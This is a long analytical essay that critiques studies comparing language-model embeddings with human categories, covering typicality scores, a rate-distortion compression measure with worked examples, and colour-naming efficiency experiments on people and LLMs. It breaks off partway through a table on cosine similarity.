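In the abstract of the final version, Shani and colleagues write that encoder models match human categories better than much larger decoder models do. They take this to suggest that understanding and generation rely on distinct mechanisms. The evidence better supports the narrower claim in their early version that design or training matters as well as size, which they based on BERT's strong results.

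Among encoders trained only on text, BERT-large accounts for most of the advantage. RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large are encoders of about the same size, but RoBERTa's typicality correlations are close to zero everywhere. The decoders Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 70B beat both encoders on static typicality in all three datasets. In the appendix table of static AMI scores, Gemma 2 9B averages 0.14, about the same as RoBERTa and slightly above DeBERTa. If processing text in both directions made a model's categories human-like, RoBERTa and DeBERTa should have done better.

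CLIP is a poor example of an encoder in this sense. Its text half is called an encoder because it turns a caption into a vector, but it reads the caption from left to right, as a decoder does. CLIP also learned from images. Training moved each caption's vector closer to the matching picture's vector, so CLIP may have learned something about how typical birds look. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts*, a 2024 study of typicality, lists a CLIP-based model as multimodal, separately from its eight language models and ten vision models. Word2Vec, which learned without images, did better than CLIP on the two larger datasets, so images can't be essential for a good score.

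Shani and colleagues' results for two versions of CLIP are also closer to one independent result than two. The version names, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, describe the image encoders. The text encoders have the same number of parameters and nearly identical scores for their static embeddings.

Using the static scores to compare encoders and decoders has a more basic problem. A model looks up its static embeddings before any layer combines information from different words, so whether it processes text in one direction or both can affect them only through training. How much information the embeddings have to hold may matter more. Word2Vec has little besides its vectors, so they must hold everything it learns about a word. In a model with 80 layers, the input embeddings can be little more than labels because later layers can compute the meaning. That would fit the low static scores of the largest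 Llama and Qwen models, but it doesn't explain why typicality remains weak in their later layers.

The way models divide words into tokens is another possible cause, although Shani and colleagues found no relation between token counts and results across the full set of models. BERT uses an average of 1.65 tokens per item in these lists, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa use 2.30. Averaging the vectors of word fragments seems a poor way to get a word's static embedding, which could put RoBERTa and DeBERTa at a disadvantage. Gemma also averages 1.65, and its second generation has some of the best static scores among the decoders, but the first Gemma models use just as few tokens and do badly.

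Shani and colleagues also tried to rule out differences in training text by comparing GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5, the only model families they could match on training data. Encoders again had higher AMI, and they also scored better on the compression measure. However, T5 is the only one of the four families with an encoder, and it also has a decoder and was trained on a different task from the others. The researchers acknowledge that the check cannot remove every confounding factor. A cleaner test would train an encoder and a decoder of the same size on the same text, with the same tokens, and compare several runs of each.

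### Other languages and newer models

In later revisions, Shani and colleagues added results for Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. The models' embeddings were more compressed in all four languages than in English, and the smallest models compressed the most. They attribute this to the smaller amount of training text in those languages. Because the original ratings came from people in the United States, translating the items can show whether a model treats "Vogel" as it treats "bird", but not whether it ranks birds as German speakers do. This limitation matters because Gupta and colleagues found that typicality rankings differ between languages.

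None of the models was at the frontier when the paper's final version appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The newest in the typicality tables date from 2024. The method requires direct access to a model's internal vectors, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not give to outside researchers. Larger open models could be tested, but the existing results give little reason to expect that size alone would improve the typicality scores. With static embeddings, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored 0.16 on both larger datasets, better than the smaller Llamas but well below Word2Vec. At the best clustering layer, Llama 3 70B scored lower on both datasets than the 8-billion-parameter version.

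## Scoring human and model categories for compression

Besides using AMI to measure agreement, Shani and colleagues scored human categories and model clusters on how well each balances short descriptions against lost detail. The model clusters scored better, and the researchers concluded that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. The scores don't support that conclusion, because the clusters came from k-means, which finds compact groups in the model's own vector space. Human categories would very likely score worse in that space even if the model's vectors reflected human judgement perfectly.

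### Rate-distortion theory

Lossy compression discards information, so the original can't be recovered exactly. MP3 and JPEG files, for example, keep what listeners and viewers are likely to notice and drop much of the rest. Princeton AI's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* applies the idea to language models, which reduce tens of terabytes of training text to gigabytes but can still recall specific facts from specific web pages.

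Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, treats lossy compression as a trade-off. The rate R is the number of bits that a description carries about the original. The distortion D is the average error that remains for someone who has only the description. The aim is to find the description that minimises

R + λD

where λ is the number of bits that it is worth spending to avoid one unit of error. A small λ favours short, crude descriptions and a large λ favours long, exact ones.

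A category label is also a lossy description. Someone who hears "bird" and pictures a robin will be slightly wrong if the bird is a sparrow and very wrong if it is a penguin. A more specific description, such as "small brown bird", reduces the error but takes longer to say.

The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, is a related method that doesn't need a measure of error. It compresses X into a description Z by minimising I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), where Y is what the description should preserve information about. If X is everything about a bird's appearance and Y is whether it can fly, a good description can leave out the colour of the feathers but not the size of the wings.

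Shani and colleagues had no such Y for their word lists. They kept the term for the number of bits, which both theories share, and used distance in embedding space to represent lost meaning.

### How the score works

The resulting compression score is

L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

where X is an item and C is its group. The term I(X;C), called complexity, is the mutual information between items and groups. To calculate distortion, take the average vector of each group, measure the squared distance from each item to its group's average, and average those squared distances over all the items. A lower L counts as more efficient. The main comparison used β = 1.

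Complexity has the same formula as in the example with birds and furniture: log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n, for N items in groups of size n. The shares n/N add up to 1, so log₂ N can move inside the sum:

I(X;C) = Σ (n/N) (log₂ N − log₂ n) = −Σ (n/N) log₂ (n/N)

For a fixed grouping, complexity is the entropy of the group sizes, so it depends on how many items are in each group but not on which items they are. Ten equal groups have a complexity of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, whether they are categories such as birds and fruit or random sets of words. Only distortion can distinguish a sensible grouping from a random one with the same group sizes.

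If all the items are in one group, complexity is zero and L is β times the variance of the whole set (the average squared distance of the items from their overall average). If every item is in its own group, distortion is zero and L is log₂ N, which is 5.58 for the 48 items in Rosch's 1973 study and 9.11 for the 552 items from 1975. By this measure, a grouping is worth having only if its L is lower than in both of these extreme cases.

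### The claim that models compress more

Shani and colleagues ran k-means on the models' embeddings for a range of K, the number of clusters, and compared the L of the resulting clusters with that of the human categories. The model clusters had lower (better) L on all three datasets at most values of K. Static embeddings had lower L than contextual ones, and both had lower L than the human categories.

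The researchers also found that human categories had higher mean cluster entropy, meaning more variety within each category. This differs from the entropy of the group sizes. An early version of the paper plots it, but the published version neither plots nor defines it. The finding adds little to the argument because k-means tends to produce compact clusters, so human categories would probably look more varied by most measures of spread in the same space.

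Shani and colleagues suggest that human concepts also have to support causal reasoning, communication and generalisation to new situations, and that these demands favour categories that look untidy by statistical measures. They therefore don't see the higher human score as a defect, and in their ICLR abstract they call for models that preserve such "inefficiencies". The claim reached a wider audience through articles such as TechTalks' *Why LLMs don’t think like you* (2025), which describes models as favouring "aggressive statistical compression over the contextual richness that defines human thought".

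Human concepts probably do serve all those purposes. The question is whether a difference in L is evidence of it.

### An example with six animals

Suppose each of a model's vectors is a single number, so the animals lie on a line. Robin is at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 5, trout at 6, salmon at 7 and cod at 8. Penguin is close to the fish, perhaps because people who write about penguins often mention swimming and the sea.

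People would group the animals into three birds and three fish. The birds average 2, and their squared distances from that average are 4, 1 and 9. The fish average 7, with squared distances of 1, 0 and 1. The squared distances total 16, and dividing by six animals gives a distortion of 2.67. Two equal groups have a complexity of 1 bit, so L is 3.67.

K-means with K = 2 instead puts robin and sparrow in one group and penguin with the three fish in the other. The group averages are 0.5 and 6.5, and the squared distances from them add up to only 5.5.

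| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 0 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Human: birds and fish | 1 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| K-means: robin and sparrow, then the rest | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| Each animal alone | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 |

The k-means grouping has half the L of the human one, even though it has classed the penguin as a fish.

This holds in general, because k-means searches for the grouping with the lowest distortion in the same space used to score both groupings. With the same K, the human categories can at best tie the best possible k-means result on distortion. K-means sometimes settles on a worse grouping, and Shani and colleagues averaged over 100 random starts instead of keeping the best one, so the human categories could occasionally have lower distortion. But they are at a large disadvantage because they weren't fitted to the model's vectors.

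The same thing would happen if the vectors came from people. Psychologists can ask people how similar various animals are and use the answers to place similar animals close together on a map. Many people would say that penguins are somewhat like fish but still class them as birds. K-means on that map could find groups at least as compact as people's own categories, and usually more so. The paper's reasoning would then lead to the contradictory conclusion that people compress more aggressively than they do.

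The paper also doesn't specify which vectors the researchers used to calculate the human score. Calculating distortion requires vectors, and a list of which items people call birds doesn't include any. If the researchers used each model's own vectors, then the human categories had the disadvantage described above, and there should be a different human score for each model. If they used other vectors, the human and model distortions are in different units, and a difference between them is hard to interpret.

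### What a low score means

The researcher computes K-means clusters from the model's vectors. The model keeps separate vectors for robin and penguin rather than replacing them with a cluster average, and its later layers can use any difference between them. A different K or clustering method would change L without changing the model. A low L therefore shows that the vectors form compact groups at a given scale, but not that the model has discarded information about the items.

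Language models compress their training text, in the sense that Princeton AI describes, but L doesn't measure how much of that text a model has kept. It also doesn't measure everything people know about the items. For example, someone who calls a penguin a bird usually also knows that it swims.

Even if we accept that the clusters represent the model's concepts, a low L doesn't imply that meaning has been lost. Shani and colleagues define distortion as the measure of lost meaning and describe low distortion as a sign of "tight, semantically coherent clusters". But they also write that aggressive compressors reach low values of L by sacrificing nuance. Losing nuance would increase distortion, which would raise L unless complexity fell by enough to offset it. To show that models make this exchange, the researchers would need to report complexity and distortion separately for people and models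 at the same K, and find that the models had lower complexity and higher distortion. L alone can't show this, and the bias of k-means makes higher distortion for the models unlikely.

Two other results in the paper also fit poorly with the idea that low L means less human-like concepts. In the comparison of four model families with similar training data, the encoders had lower L than the decoders and agreed better with human categories. Static embeddings also had lower L than contextual ones, and the best typicality correlations for CLIP and BERT-large came from their static embeddings. If low L reflected a loss of fine distinctions, we would expect the encoders and static embeddings to match human judgments less well.

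### The effect of rescaling the vectors

Complexity is in bits, while distortion is in squared units of whatever scale the model's vectors happen to have. Multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies distortion by 100 and leaves complexity unchanged, although every animal is exactly as close to the others as before, relative to the rest. Here are the values of L for the six animals at three scales:

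| Grouping | Positions ÷ 10 | Original positions | Positions × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 0.09 | 8.92 | 891.67 |
| Human | 1.03 | 3.67 | 267.67 |
| K-means | 0.93 | 1.83 | 92.58 |
| Each animal alone | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

Putting all the animals in one group is most efficient at the smallest scale, while treating each animal separately is most efficient at the largest. K-means does best of the four only at the original scale.

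Giving every vector a length of 1 would fix the scale, but with β = 1, no division of the items could then score better than putting them all in one group, so the ideal conceptual system by this measure would have a single concept. For example, dividing the items into two equal groups would add 1 bit of complexity but reduce distortion by at most 1, because the variance of the whole set would be at most 1.

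Scale matters most when comparing models with each other. Typical vector lengths can differ between models for reasons unrelated to concepts, and someone could even rescale a model's vectors and adjust its other weights without changing the text it produces. Shani and colleagues report that encoders had lower distortion than every decoder at each level of complexity. This could be because the encoders' vectors form clearer groups or because they are shorter.

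The researchers did examine the effect of β, which is closely related to vector length because making every vector s times as long has the same effect on L as multiplying β by s². As β changed, the ratio of distortion to complexity stayed nearly constant for encoders and varied more for decoders. The researchers took this to mean that encoders preserve conceptual structure better under compression. But for a fixed set of clusters, neither distortion nor complexity depends on β. Unless the researchers chose new clusters for each value of β, the ratio can have changed only because they multiplied distortion by β. A nearly constant ratio would then mean only that distortion was small, and short vectors would also make it small.

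### Lopsided clusters

A grouping can also get a low L if its clusters are very unequal in size. Suppose nine of the 552 words in Rosch's 1975 data have vectors far from all the others. K-means with K = 10 might give each of the nine its own cluster and put the remaining 543 words together. The complexity would be only 0.17 bits, compared with 3.32 for ten equal groups. If the vectors were short enough, L would be far lower than for the human categories, even though the clusters would be nearly useless for telling birds from furniture.

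The human categories could not get lower complexity scores from uneven sizes, because psychologists had already decided how many items to include in each. Rosch's 1973 categories are all the same size, so their complexity is the maximum for eight groups. The 1975 categories are nearly equal in size, and their complexity is close to the maximum for ten. These scores reflect how researchers composed their lists rather than how finely people divide up the world. Including more bird names would change the scores even if people thought about birds in the same way.

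Some of the published scores suggest that lopsided clusters may have been a problem. An appendix table lists L scores for 13 models, which range from 1.32 to 2.47. The table doesn't specify K or the dataset, but all 13 scores are below the 3.32 bits that ten equal groups would score even with no distortion. Natural logarithms, which some software uses by default, would lower that figure to 2.30, but nine of the models would still be below it.

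The scores also limit how evenly the items can be spread. The entropy of a grouping is never less than −log₂ of the largest group's share, so that share must be at least 2 to the power of −L. The lowest score in the table is 1.32, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, so at least 40% of the items were in a single cluster. That would be normal with two clusters but very uneven with ten. Uneven clusters could also help explain why the appendix gives the largest Llama and Qwen models AMI scores close to zero. Publishing the cluster sizes would settle whether they do.

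### Compression and benchmark performance

Shani and colleagues used the same 13 scores to check whether compression is related to general ability. They compared L with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The models had between 0.5 billion and 9 billion parameters, and all had been through instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests.

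| Family | Models | L | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3 | 1.32 to 1.88 | 0.45 to 0.68 |
| Mistral | 1 | 1.71 | 0.60 |
| Phi | 1 | 1.91 | 0.68 |
| Qwen | 4 | 1.93 to 2.32 | 0.43 to 0.70 |
| Gemma | 4 | 2.26 to 2.47 | 0.37 to 0.72 |

The correlation between compression and benchmark accuracy was −0.202, with a p-value of 0.508. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about half the time. The researchers concluded that compression and benchmark accuracy are distinct aspects of a model's ability.

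Thirteen models are too few to establish that. By the usual calculation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.39, and a value near the lower end would mean that models with lower L do considerably better on MMLU. The Llama models' MMLU scores do rise as L falls, but the largest Gemma model has both the highest L and the highest MMLU score of all 13.

L seems to depend more on a model's family than on its ability. The four Gemma models cover almost the whole range of MMLU scores, but their L values are close together and higher than nearly all the others. This would happen if L partly reflected how each family scales its vectors, though the table doesn't rule out real differences in how the families organise concepts.

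Conklin (2026) reports in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* that how close a model's compression is to optimal predicts its results on a wide range of benchmarks, even across model families. That work treats training itself as lossy compression, whereas Shani and colleagues scored clusters of a fixed list of words. Both findings could be correct, since a model can compress its training text well whether or not k-means finds compact groups among a few hundred nouns.

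### The stated limits and a fairer comparison

Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only text, mainly in English, that the classic datasets may be biased or miss some of the complexity of human concepts, and that other models or representations might behave differently. In places they describe the models as more efficient only "by this measure", and they usually put "optimal" in quotation marks. The limits they state mostly concern how far the result generalises. They don't include the advantage that k-means has, the scale of the vectors or the sizes of the groups, which affect whether the result holds for the models and words in the study.

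Some of these problems would be easy to fix. Dividing distortion by the variance of the whole set gives the fraction of the variation that a grouping leaves unexplained, which doesn't depend on scale. With the six animals, the human grouping leaves 30% unexplained and k-means leaves 10%. Random divisions into two groups would leave 80% on average, so the human categories are much closer to the best possible grouping than to chance. The same comparison on a real model would measure how well its vectors support human categories, with k-means as the upper limit instead of a competing grouping. Researchers could also add groupings by people who sorted the whole list themselves and were free to choose the number and size of the groups.

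Even with these changes, the score would define lost meaning as distance in a model's vector space. To find out whether people's categories are efficient, researchers need to define separately what the categories should convey. Studies of colour naming do this and find that human categories are close to optimal. In contrast, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, found that some state-of-the-art models settle on low-complexity systems.

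## Colour naming and the efficiency of human categories

Researchers can say fairly exactly what a colour name ought to convey, because colours have measurable coordinates, psychologists know roughly how different any two colours look, and linguists have recorded how people name the same set of colours in more than a hundred languages. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) compared the naming systems of these languages with the best possible ones and found that people's colour categories are close to optimal. Human categories looked less efficient than clusters of a model's vectors when measured by the compression score. The two findings are compatible because they assume different purposes for categories.

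### A speaker, a word and a listener

The colour model is an application of the information bottleneck. A speaker sees a colour and describes it with one word to a listener who can't see it. Similar shades are hard to tell apart, so the speaker's meaning, m, is a spread of probability over colours, highest for the colour on show and lower for colours that look less like it. On hearing "blue", the listener averages all the meanings that the speaker might express with that word, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

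m̂(u) = Σ q(m|w) m(u)

Here u is a colour, w is the word, and q(m|w) is the probability that the speaker had meaning m in mind, given the word. The listener's reconstruction, m̂, is a broader distribution covering all the blues.

Zaslavsky and colleagues modelled each meaning as a bell curve around one colour in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between nearby colours matches how different they look to people. Each curve is about as wide as the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart.

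A vocabulary's complexity, I(M;W), is the number of bits that its words carry about the speaker's meanings. Its accuracy, I(W;U), is the number of bits that they carry about the colour itself, and it is high when the listener's spread is close to the speaker's. The best vocabulary minimises

F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where β is how many bits of complexity it is worth spending to gain one bit of accuracy. A word can't tell the listener more about the colour than it tells them about the speaker's meaning, so accuracy is never higher than complexity. If β is 1 or less, no vocabulary does better than a single word for everything.

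Suppose scarlet, crimson, navy and sky blue are the only colours, and all four are equally common. The speaker never confuses a red with a blue, but is only 75% sure which of the two reds or two blues the colour is.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F (β = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 | −0.50 |
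| One word for scarlet and navy, one for crimson and sky blue | 1 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | 0.22 |

The two vocabularies with two words are equally complex, but the listener learns very little from the one that mixes reds with blues. Using four words adds another bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy, because the speaker is unsure of the exact shade. Four words are better than two only if β is above about 5.3.

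Zaslavsky and colleagues measure how far a language falls short of the best possible system by its efficiency loss:

ε = (F − F*) / β

where F* is the lowest value that any vocabulary could reach at that β. Nobody knows what β a language "uses", so they choose the value that brings the language closest to its optimum. This avoids penalising languages for having few colour words or many. The red and blue vocabulary in the example has no efficiency loss, and a single word has none either at β = 1. The vocabulary that mixes reds with blues loses at least 0.81 bits whatever the value of β.

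### Colour names in 110 languages

The main data came from the World Color Survey, which covers 110 unwritten languages of non-industrialised societies. An average of 24 speakers per language named 330 coloured chips, one at a time, according to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*. Zaslavsky and colleagues added English data that another team had collected with the same chips.

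The average efficiency loss was 0.18 bits, with β just above 1 (about 1.03). To check whether any sensible-looking system would do as well, the researchers made 39 variants of each language's system by shifting its categories around the colour wheel, so that "red" might cover the oranges and "orange" the yellows. The actual system had a better trade-off than all its variants in 93% of the languages, and a better one than most of them in the rest. The test is demanding because the shifted categories still group similar colours together.

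One weakness of the model is that it depends on how often people talk about each colour, which the researchers estimated from the naming data. This could make the languages look efficient by construction, so they estimated the frequencies from some languages and tested the others. When they assumed that all colours were equally common, the average loss rose only to 0.24 bits, but the languages resembled the optimal systems much less.

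The model also explains some of the disagreement between speakers. An optimal vocabulary often has soft boundaries, so a colour that two words describe about equally well should sometimes get one and sometimes the other. Speakers in the survey also don't agree on a name for some colours. People's inconsistent answers about borderline cases are therefore compatible with an efficient vocabulary, at least for colours.

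As β gradually rises, the optimal system splits into more categories. They appear in roughly the order that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for the history of colour words: dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. The main mismatch is yellow, which appears first in the optimal systems, whereas the simplest languages in the survey have words for black, white and red but no dominant yellow category.

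### Containers and animals

Furniture and birds have no counterpart to CIELAB, so extending the method beyond colour requires another source of meanings. For household containers, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, used people's judgements of similarity. In an earlier study, 65 Dutch speakers had sorted pictures of 192 containers into piles. The more often people put two containers in the same pile, the more the speaker's meanings for them overlapped in the model.

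Other participants had named the same pictures in Dutch or French. The efficiency loss was between 0.16 and 0.18 bits for both languages, whether the speakers were monolingual or bilingual. The researchers also created 10,000 artificial systems per language by randomly reassigning the naming patterns among the containers. These lost about 0.3 bits on average, and none was as efficient as the real language. But this test is much easier to pass than the one for colour, since the shuffled words no longer group similar objects. The two languages are also closely related, and all the similarity judgements came from Dutch speakers.

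The animal study deals with categories more like those in Rosch's lists, but it is less direct. Its meanings came from 757 features, such as "is big" and "is edible", that Dutch speakers had listed for 113 animals. The researchers calculated the optimal systems with two, three and four categories. Fish separated from the rest first, then worms and insects did, and then birds split from mammals.

They compared this order with the one the anthropologist Cecil Brown proposed in 1984 from data on 144 languages. In Brown's sequence, words for fish, bird and snake come before words for mammal and for worms and insects. The optimal systems matched Brown's sequence for fish, but worms and insects appeared too early and snakes never had their own category. The study didn't measure the efficiency of any actual language's animal names, so it offers only weak evidence that a category like "bird" is efficient.

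### Efficient systems that no language uses

A colour-naming system can be efficient without resembling human ones. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, generated 800 artificial colour vocabularies by picking random colours as category centres and making each word more likely to be used for colours near its centre. These vocabularies tended to be more efficient than real languages, yet 38% were clearly unlike any language in the survey. A language model's colour categories could therefore be close to the theoretical limit of efficiency and still be unlike human ones, so a comparison with people also has to check which colours share a name.

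Carlsson and colleagues then asked how languages might become efficient without anyone designing them. One proposal is iterated learning, in which each generation learns a vocabulary from a limited number of examples produced by the previous generation. Learners have to guess the names of colours that weren't among the examples, so the vocabulary changes as it is passed on. In a 2013 experiment by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, people learned random colour vocabularies in this way, and after several generations the vocabularies looked much like those of real languages.

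Carlsson and colleagues repeated the process with pairs of small neural networks. In some runs the networks also played a game in which one named a colour and the other tried to pick it out. With both learning and communication, the vocabularies were efficient (a median loss of 0.07 bits), about as complex as those of real languages and often similar to them. Communication alone produced vocabularies that were too complex, while learning alone tended to produce ones that were too simple, with a single word covering every colour in about 6% of runs.

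These networks had learned nothing from text, so efficient colour categories don't have to come from imitating human writing. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues also found human-like trade-offs between accuracy and complexity in networks that played a colour-discrimination game. They attributed these trade-offs to the use of separate words rather than to human biology. But Carlsson and colleagues built some human information into their simulation. Their networks received colours as CIELAB coordinates and were most often shown the colours that human naming data suggested people talk about most.

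### How language models name colours

Imel and Zaslavsky applied the same measures to 39 models from six families: Gemini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-2. They showed each model the survey's 330 colours one at a time and asked it to choose from 14 English colour words, including peach, lavender and maroon. Text-only models received each colour as sRGB values, three numbers for its red, green and blue components. Models that accept images also did the task with a coloured square.

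No model matched English speakers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B came close, while many others used simpler systems than English or had no coherent categories. In general, larger models and instruction-tuned models were closer to English and more efficient. Among the exceptions, Imel and Zaslavsky single out Llama 3.3 70B, a very large instruction-tuned model that still fell short.

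The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model given the colours as images produced categories that differed from those of English but resembled those of Mayoruna, a language in the World Color Survey. Neither model's training data is likely to have included much about Mayoruna colour words. Both models would have counted as failures if they had been scored only against English.

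Showing the models the colours helped smaller models but not larger ones, some of which got worse. The format of the colour coordinates mattered much more. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave the four best models CIELAB coordinates, which reflect how colours look to people better than red, green and blue (RGB) values do, the models' categories became noisy and much less like English. Web pages often list colour names beside RGB values, so the models may have learned how people label those numbers without learning which colours look alike.

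OLMo's developers publish versions of the model saved during training, so Imel and Zaslavsky could see when its colour categories appeared. Agreement with English rose only slightly during the first stage of training, on up to 6 trillion tokens, then jumped within 1,000 steps of the second stage, which used a smaller, curated dataset. That dataset included examples of instructions, which fits the better results of instruction-tuned models, but it also included academic and other high-quality text, so the instructions may not have caused the jump. The model may also have learned about colour earlier and only later become able to use that information to answer a question.

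### Passing on an invented vocabulary

A model that names colours as English speakers do could just be repeating what it has read. To test for a more general tendency towards efficient categories, Imel and Zaslavsky ran an iterated learning experiment with invented words, closely following the 2013 human study.

The first generation started from colours randomly paired with nonsense words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu". The prompt called the colour coordinates "features" and never mentioned colour. It contained six examples for each word in the vocabulary. The model then labelled all 330 colours, and a random sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation. Each chain ran for up to 13 generations, with vocabularies of two to six words or, in an extra condition, 14 words.

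Imel and Zaslavsky chose only four large instruction-tuned models, all of which had done well at naming: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. All four models' vocabularies became more efficient and more like real languages, and were near the theoretical limit after about four generations. Gemini's final systems covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three models settled at the simple end of that range. Gemini's vocabularies were also more efficient, and more like real languages, than those of the people in the 2013 study.

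Several further tests support the result for Gemini but are less favourable to the others:

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the final categories around the colour wheel | Clearly less efficient and less like real languages | Less conclusive |
| Comparison with a program that copies the label of the most similar example (14 words) | More efficient and more like real languages than the program's systems | The open models' systems were less like real languages than the program's |
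| Chains with smaller models (3 to 7 billion parameters) | Not applicable | 19 of 20 chains ended with one word for every colour |

The simpler systems of the other three models don't necessarily reflect a preference for broad categories. With 14 words, the prompt contained 84 examples, and only Gemini could sometimes recall their labels reliably. A model that can't keep track of the examples is likely to blur the distinctions between words, and the next generation then learns from its simplified answers. The procedure also didn't reward successful communication, and Carlsson and colleagues' networks drifted towards overly simple systems under similar conditions. But the people in the 2013 study had no such reward either, and their vocabularies stayed within the normal human range. The models therefore do differ from people, though the difference may be in how they learn from examples rather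 than in their concepts. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well be able to handle 84 examples.

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficiency and aren't merely mimicking their training data. They rely partly on a mathematical result about iterated learning. If all the learners in a long chain reason by the rules of probability and share the same initial expectations, the final vocabulary will reflect those expectations, whatever the starting vocabulary was.

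But a model's expectations also come from its training data. Gemini could have identified three numbers between 0 and 1 as a colour and used the invented words for categories from that data. The comparison with the copying program doesn't rule this out, because that program had no information about colour names. Imel and Zaslavsky ran the chains only with sRGB coordinates because the models had named colours so poorly from CIELAB ones. A better test of whether efficient categories can arise without familiar colour names would use coordinates that don't appear beside colour names on the web.

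Imel and Zaslavsky also tested Gemini on stimuli that people don't have common names for, 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini couldn't do the task from pairs of numbers, so they showed it pictures. Over the generations, its four categories became more compact and depended on both size and angle. This suggests it can form orderly categories without relying on existing names. But they tested only one model on the circles and didn't measure how efficient its categories were or compare them with people's.

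### Why human categories look efficient in one study and inefficient in another

Shani and colleagues cite the earlier research on colour, but they had no equivalent of U, so they used the spread of each group's vectors to measure what is lost by grouping items. Both approaches measure complexity in the same way, so the disagreement comes from how they measure this loss.

In the colour model, a good word lets a listener work out roughly what the speaker saw, and human perception determines how serious an error is. The compression score does not count what a listener can infer. In the six-animal example, calling the penguin a bird worsened the score because the penguin's vector was close to the fish, although someone who hears "bird" can correctly infer that the animal has feathers and a beak and lays eggs.

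The studies also compare human categories with different baselines. People's colour vocabularies aren't perfectly efficient, and Carlsson and colleagues' random vocabularies tend to do better. By the compression study's reasoning, those random vocabularies would compress colours more aggressively than people do. Zaslavsky and colleagues call human vocabularies near-optimal because they fall only slightly short of the limit and do better than shifted versions of themselves. Shani and colleagues report that k-means scores better than human categories, but they don't report whether human categories score better than random groups of the same sizes. Human categories could score worse than k-means but far better than chance, in which case both studies' descriptions would fit the same data.

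Even in a space based on human perception, the measured efficiency of languages depends heavily on how efficiency is defined. Zaslavsky and colleagues also scored the languages by an older definition, which compares each language with the best sharp-edged categories for the same number of words, found by a procedure very similar to k-means. The average loss by that definition was 0.70 bits instead of 0.18. One reason is that the older definition measures complexity only by the number of words, although complexity is also lower when some words are rarely used or overlap with others.

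Researchers could make a fairer comparison by using the features that people list for each item as U. They would score people's categories and a model's clusters by how much a listener could learn from each about those features. K-means would no longer have the advantage of being scored in the space where it formed its clusters. The animal data show that such lists exist for at least some of the categories in Rosch's studies.

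### From colours to furniture

The colour results are evidence against the general claim that language models compress meaning more than people do. Gemini 2.0's vocabularies covered the same range of complexity as human ones, although it was trained to predict text and follow instructions, not to find efficient categories. The other three models settled on simpler vocabularies. This is better evidence of excessive compression than a low compression score, because these models stopped making distinctions that people make, but their difficulty in learning from many examples could explain it.

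These experiments tested category boundaries rather than typicality, since models had to name a colour as red or orange but not rate how good an example of red it was. Imel and Zaslavsky compared models with people by which colours shared a name, so a model could score perfectly and still differ from people on the best example of red. The optimal systems give each colour a probability for each word, which researchers could compare with typicality ratings.

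The words also differ in how people use them. Red and orange are alternatives, as are jar and bottle, and choosing between them helps a listener identify something. "Furniture" isn't an alternative to "chair" in the same way, since a chair is both, and a speaker who wants someone to fetch a chair will say "chair". People use "furniture" to talk about everything in a room, for example, or to find the right department in a shop. A model of naming single objects may not capture what makes that category useful. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) similarly warn that explanations in this kind of research must still hold when researchers relax the model's simplifying assumptions.

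Finally, a model's difficulties with colour may not extend to furniture. The colour task requires it to connect numerical coordinates with words, and its training text probably contains far more about how people use chairs than about the coordinates of a particular shade of orange. A model that confuses orange with red when given coordinates could still know that a chair is a more typical piece of furniture than a bookend. Similarly, Gemini's success with colours doesn't show that it would rank furniture as people do.

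## Other ways to read categories from a model's internal state

The low typicality scores that Shani and colleagues reported could mean that models' vectors contain little information about typicality, or only that cosine similarity doesn't show it. Researchers have used other methods to recover information that cosine similarity can hide, including quite fine-grained human judgements, from models' internal states. The best results, though, are for features such as size and danger rather than typicality.

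### What cosine similarity can miss

Cosine similarity combines all the dimensions of two vectors into one number, and dimensions with large values count the most. Suppose a model's vectors have two dimensions, one for how common a word is and one for typicality, and "bird" is at (9, 3).

| Word | Frequency | Typicality | Cosine with "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 3 | 3 | 0.894 |
| eagle | 5 | 2 | 0.998 |
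| penguin | 6 | 1 | 0.988 |

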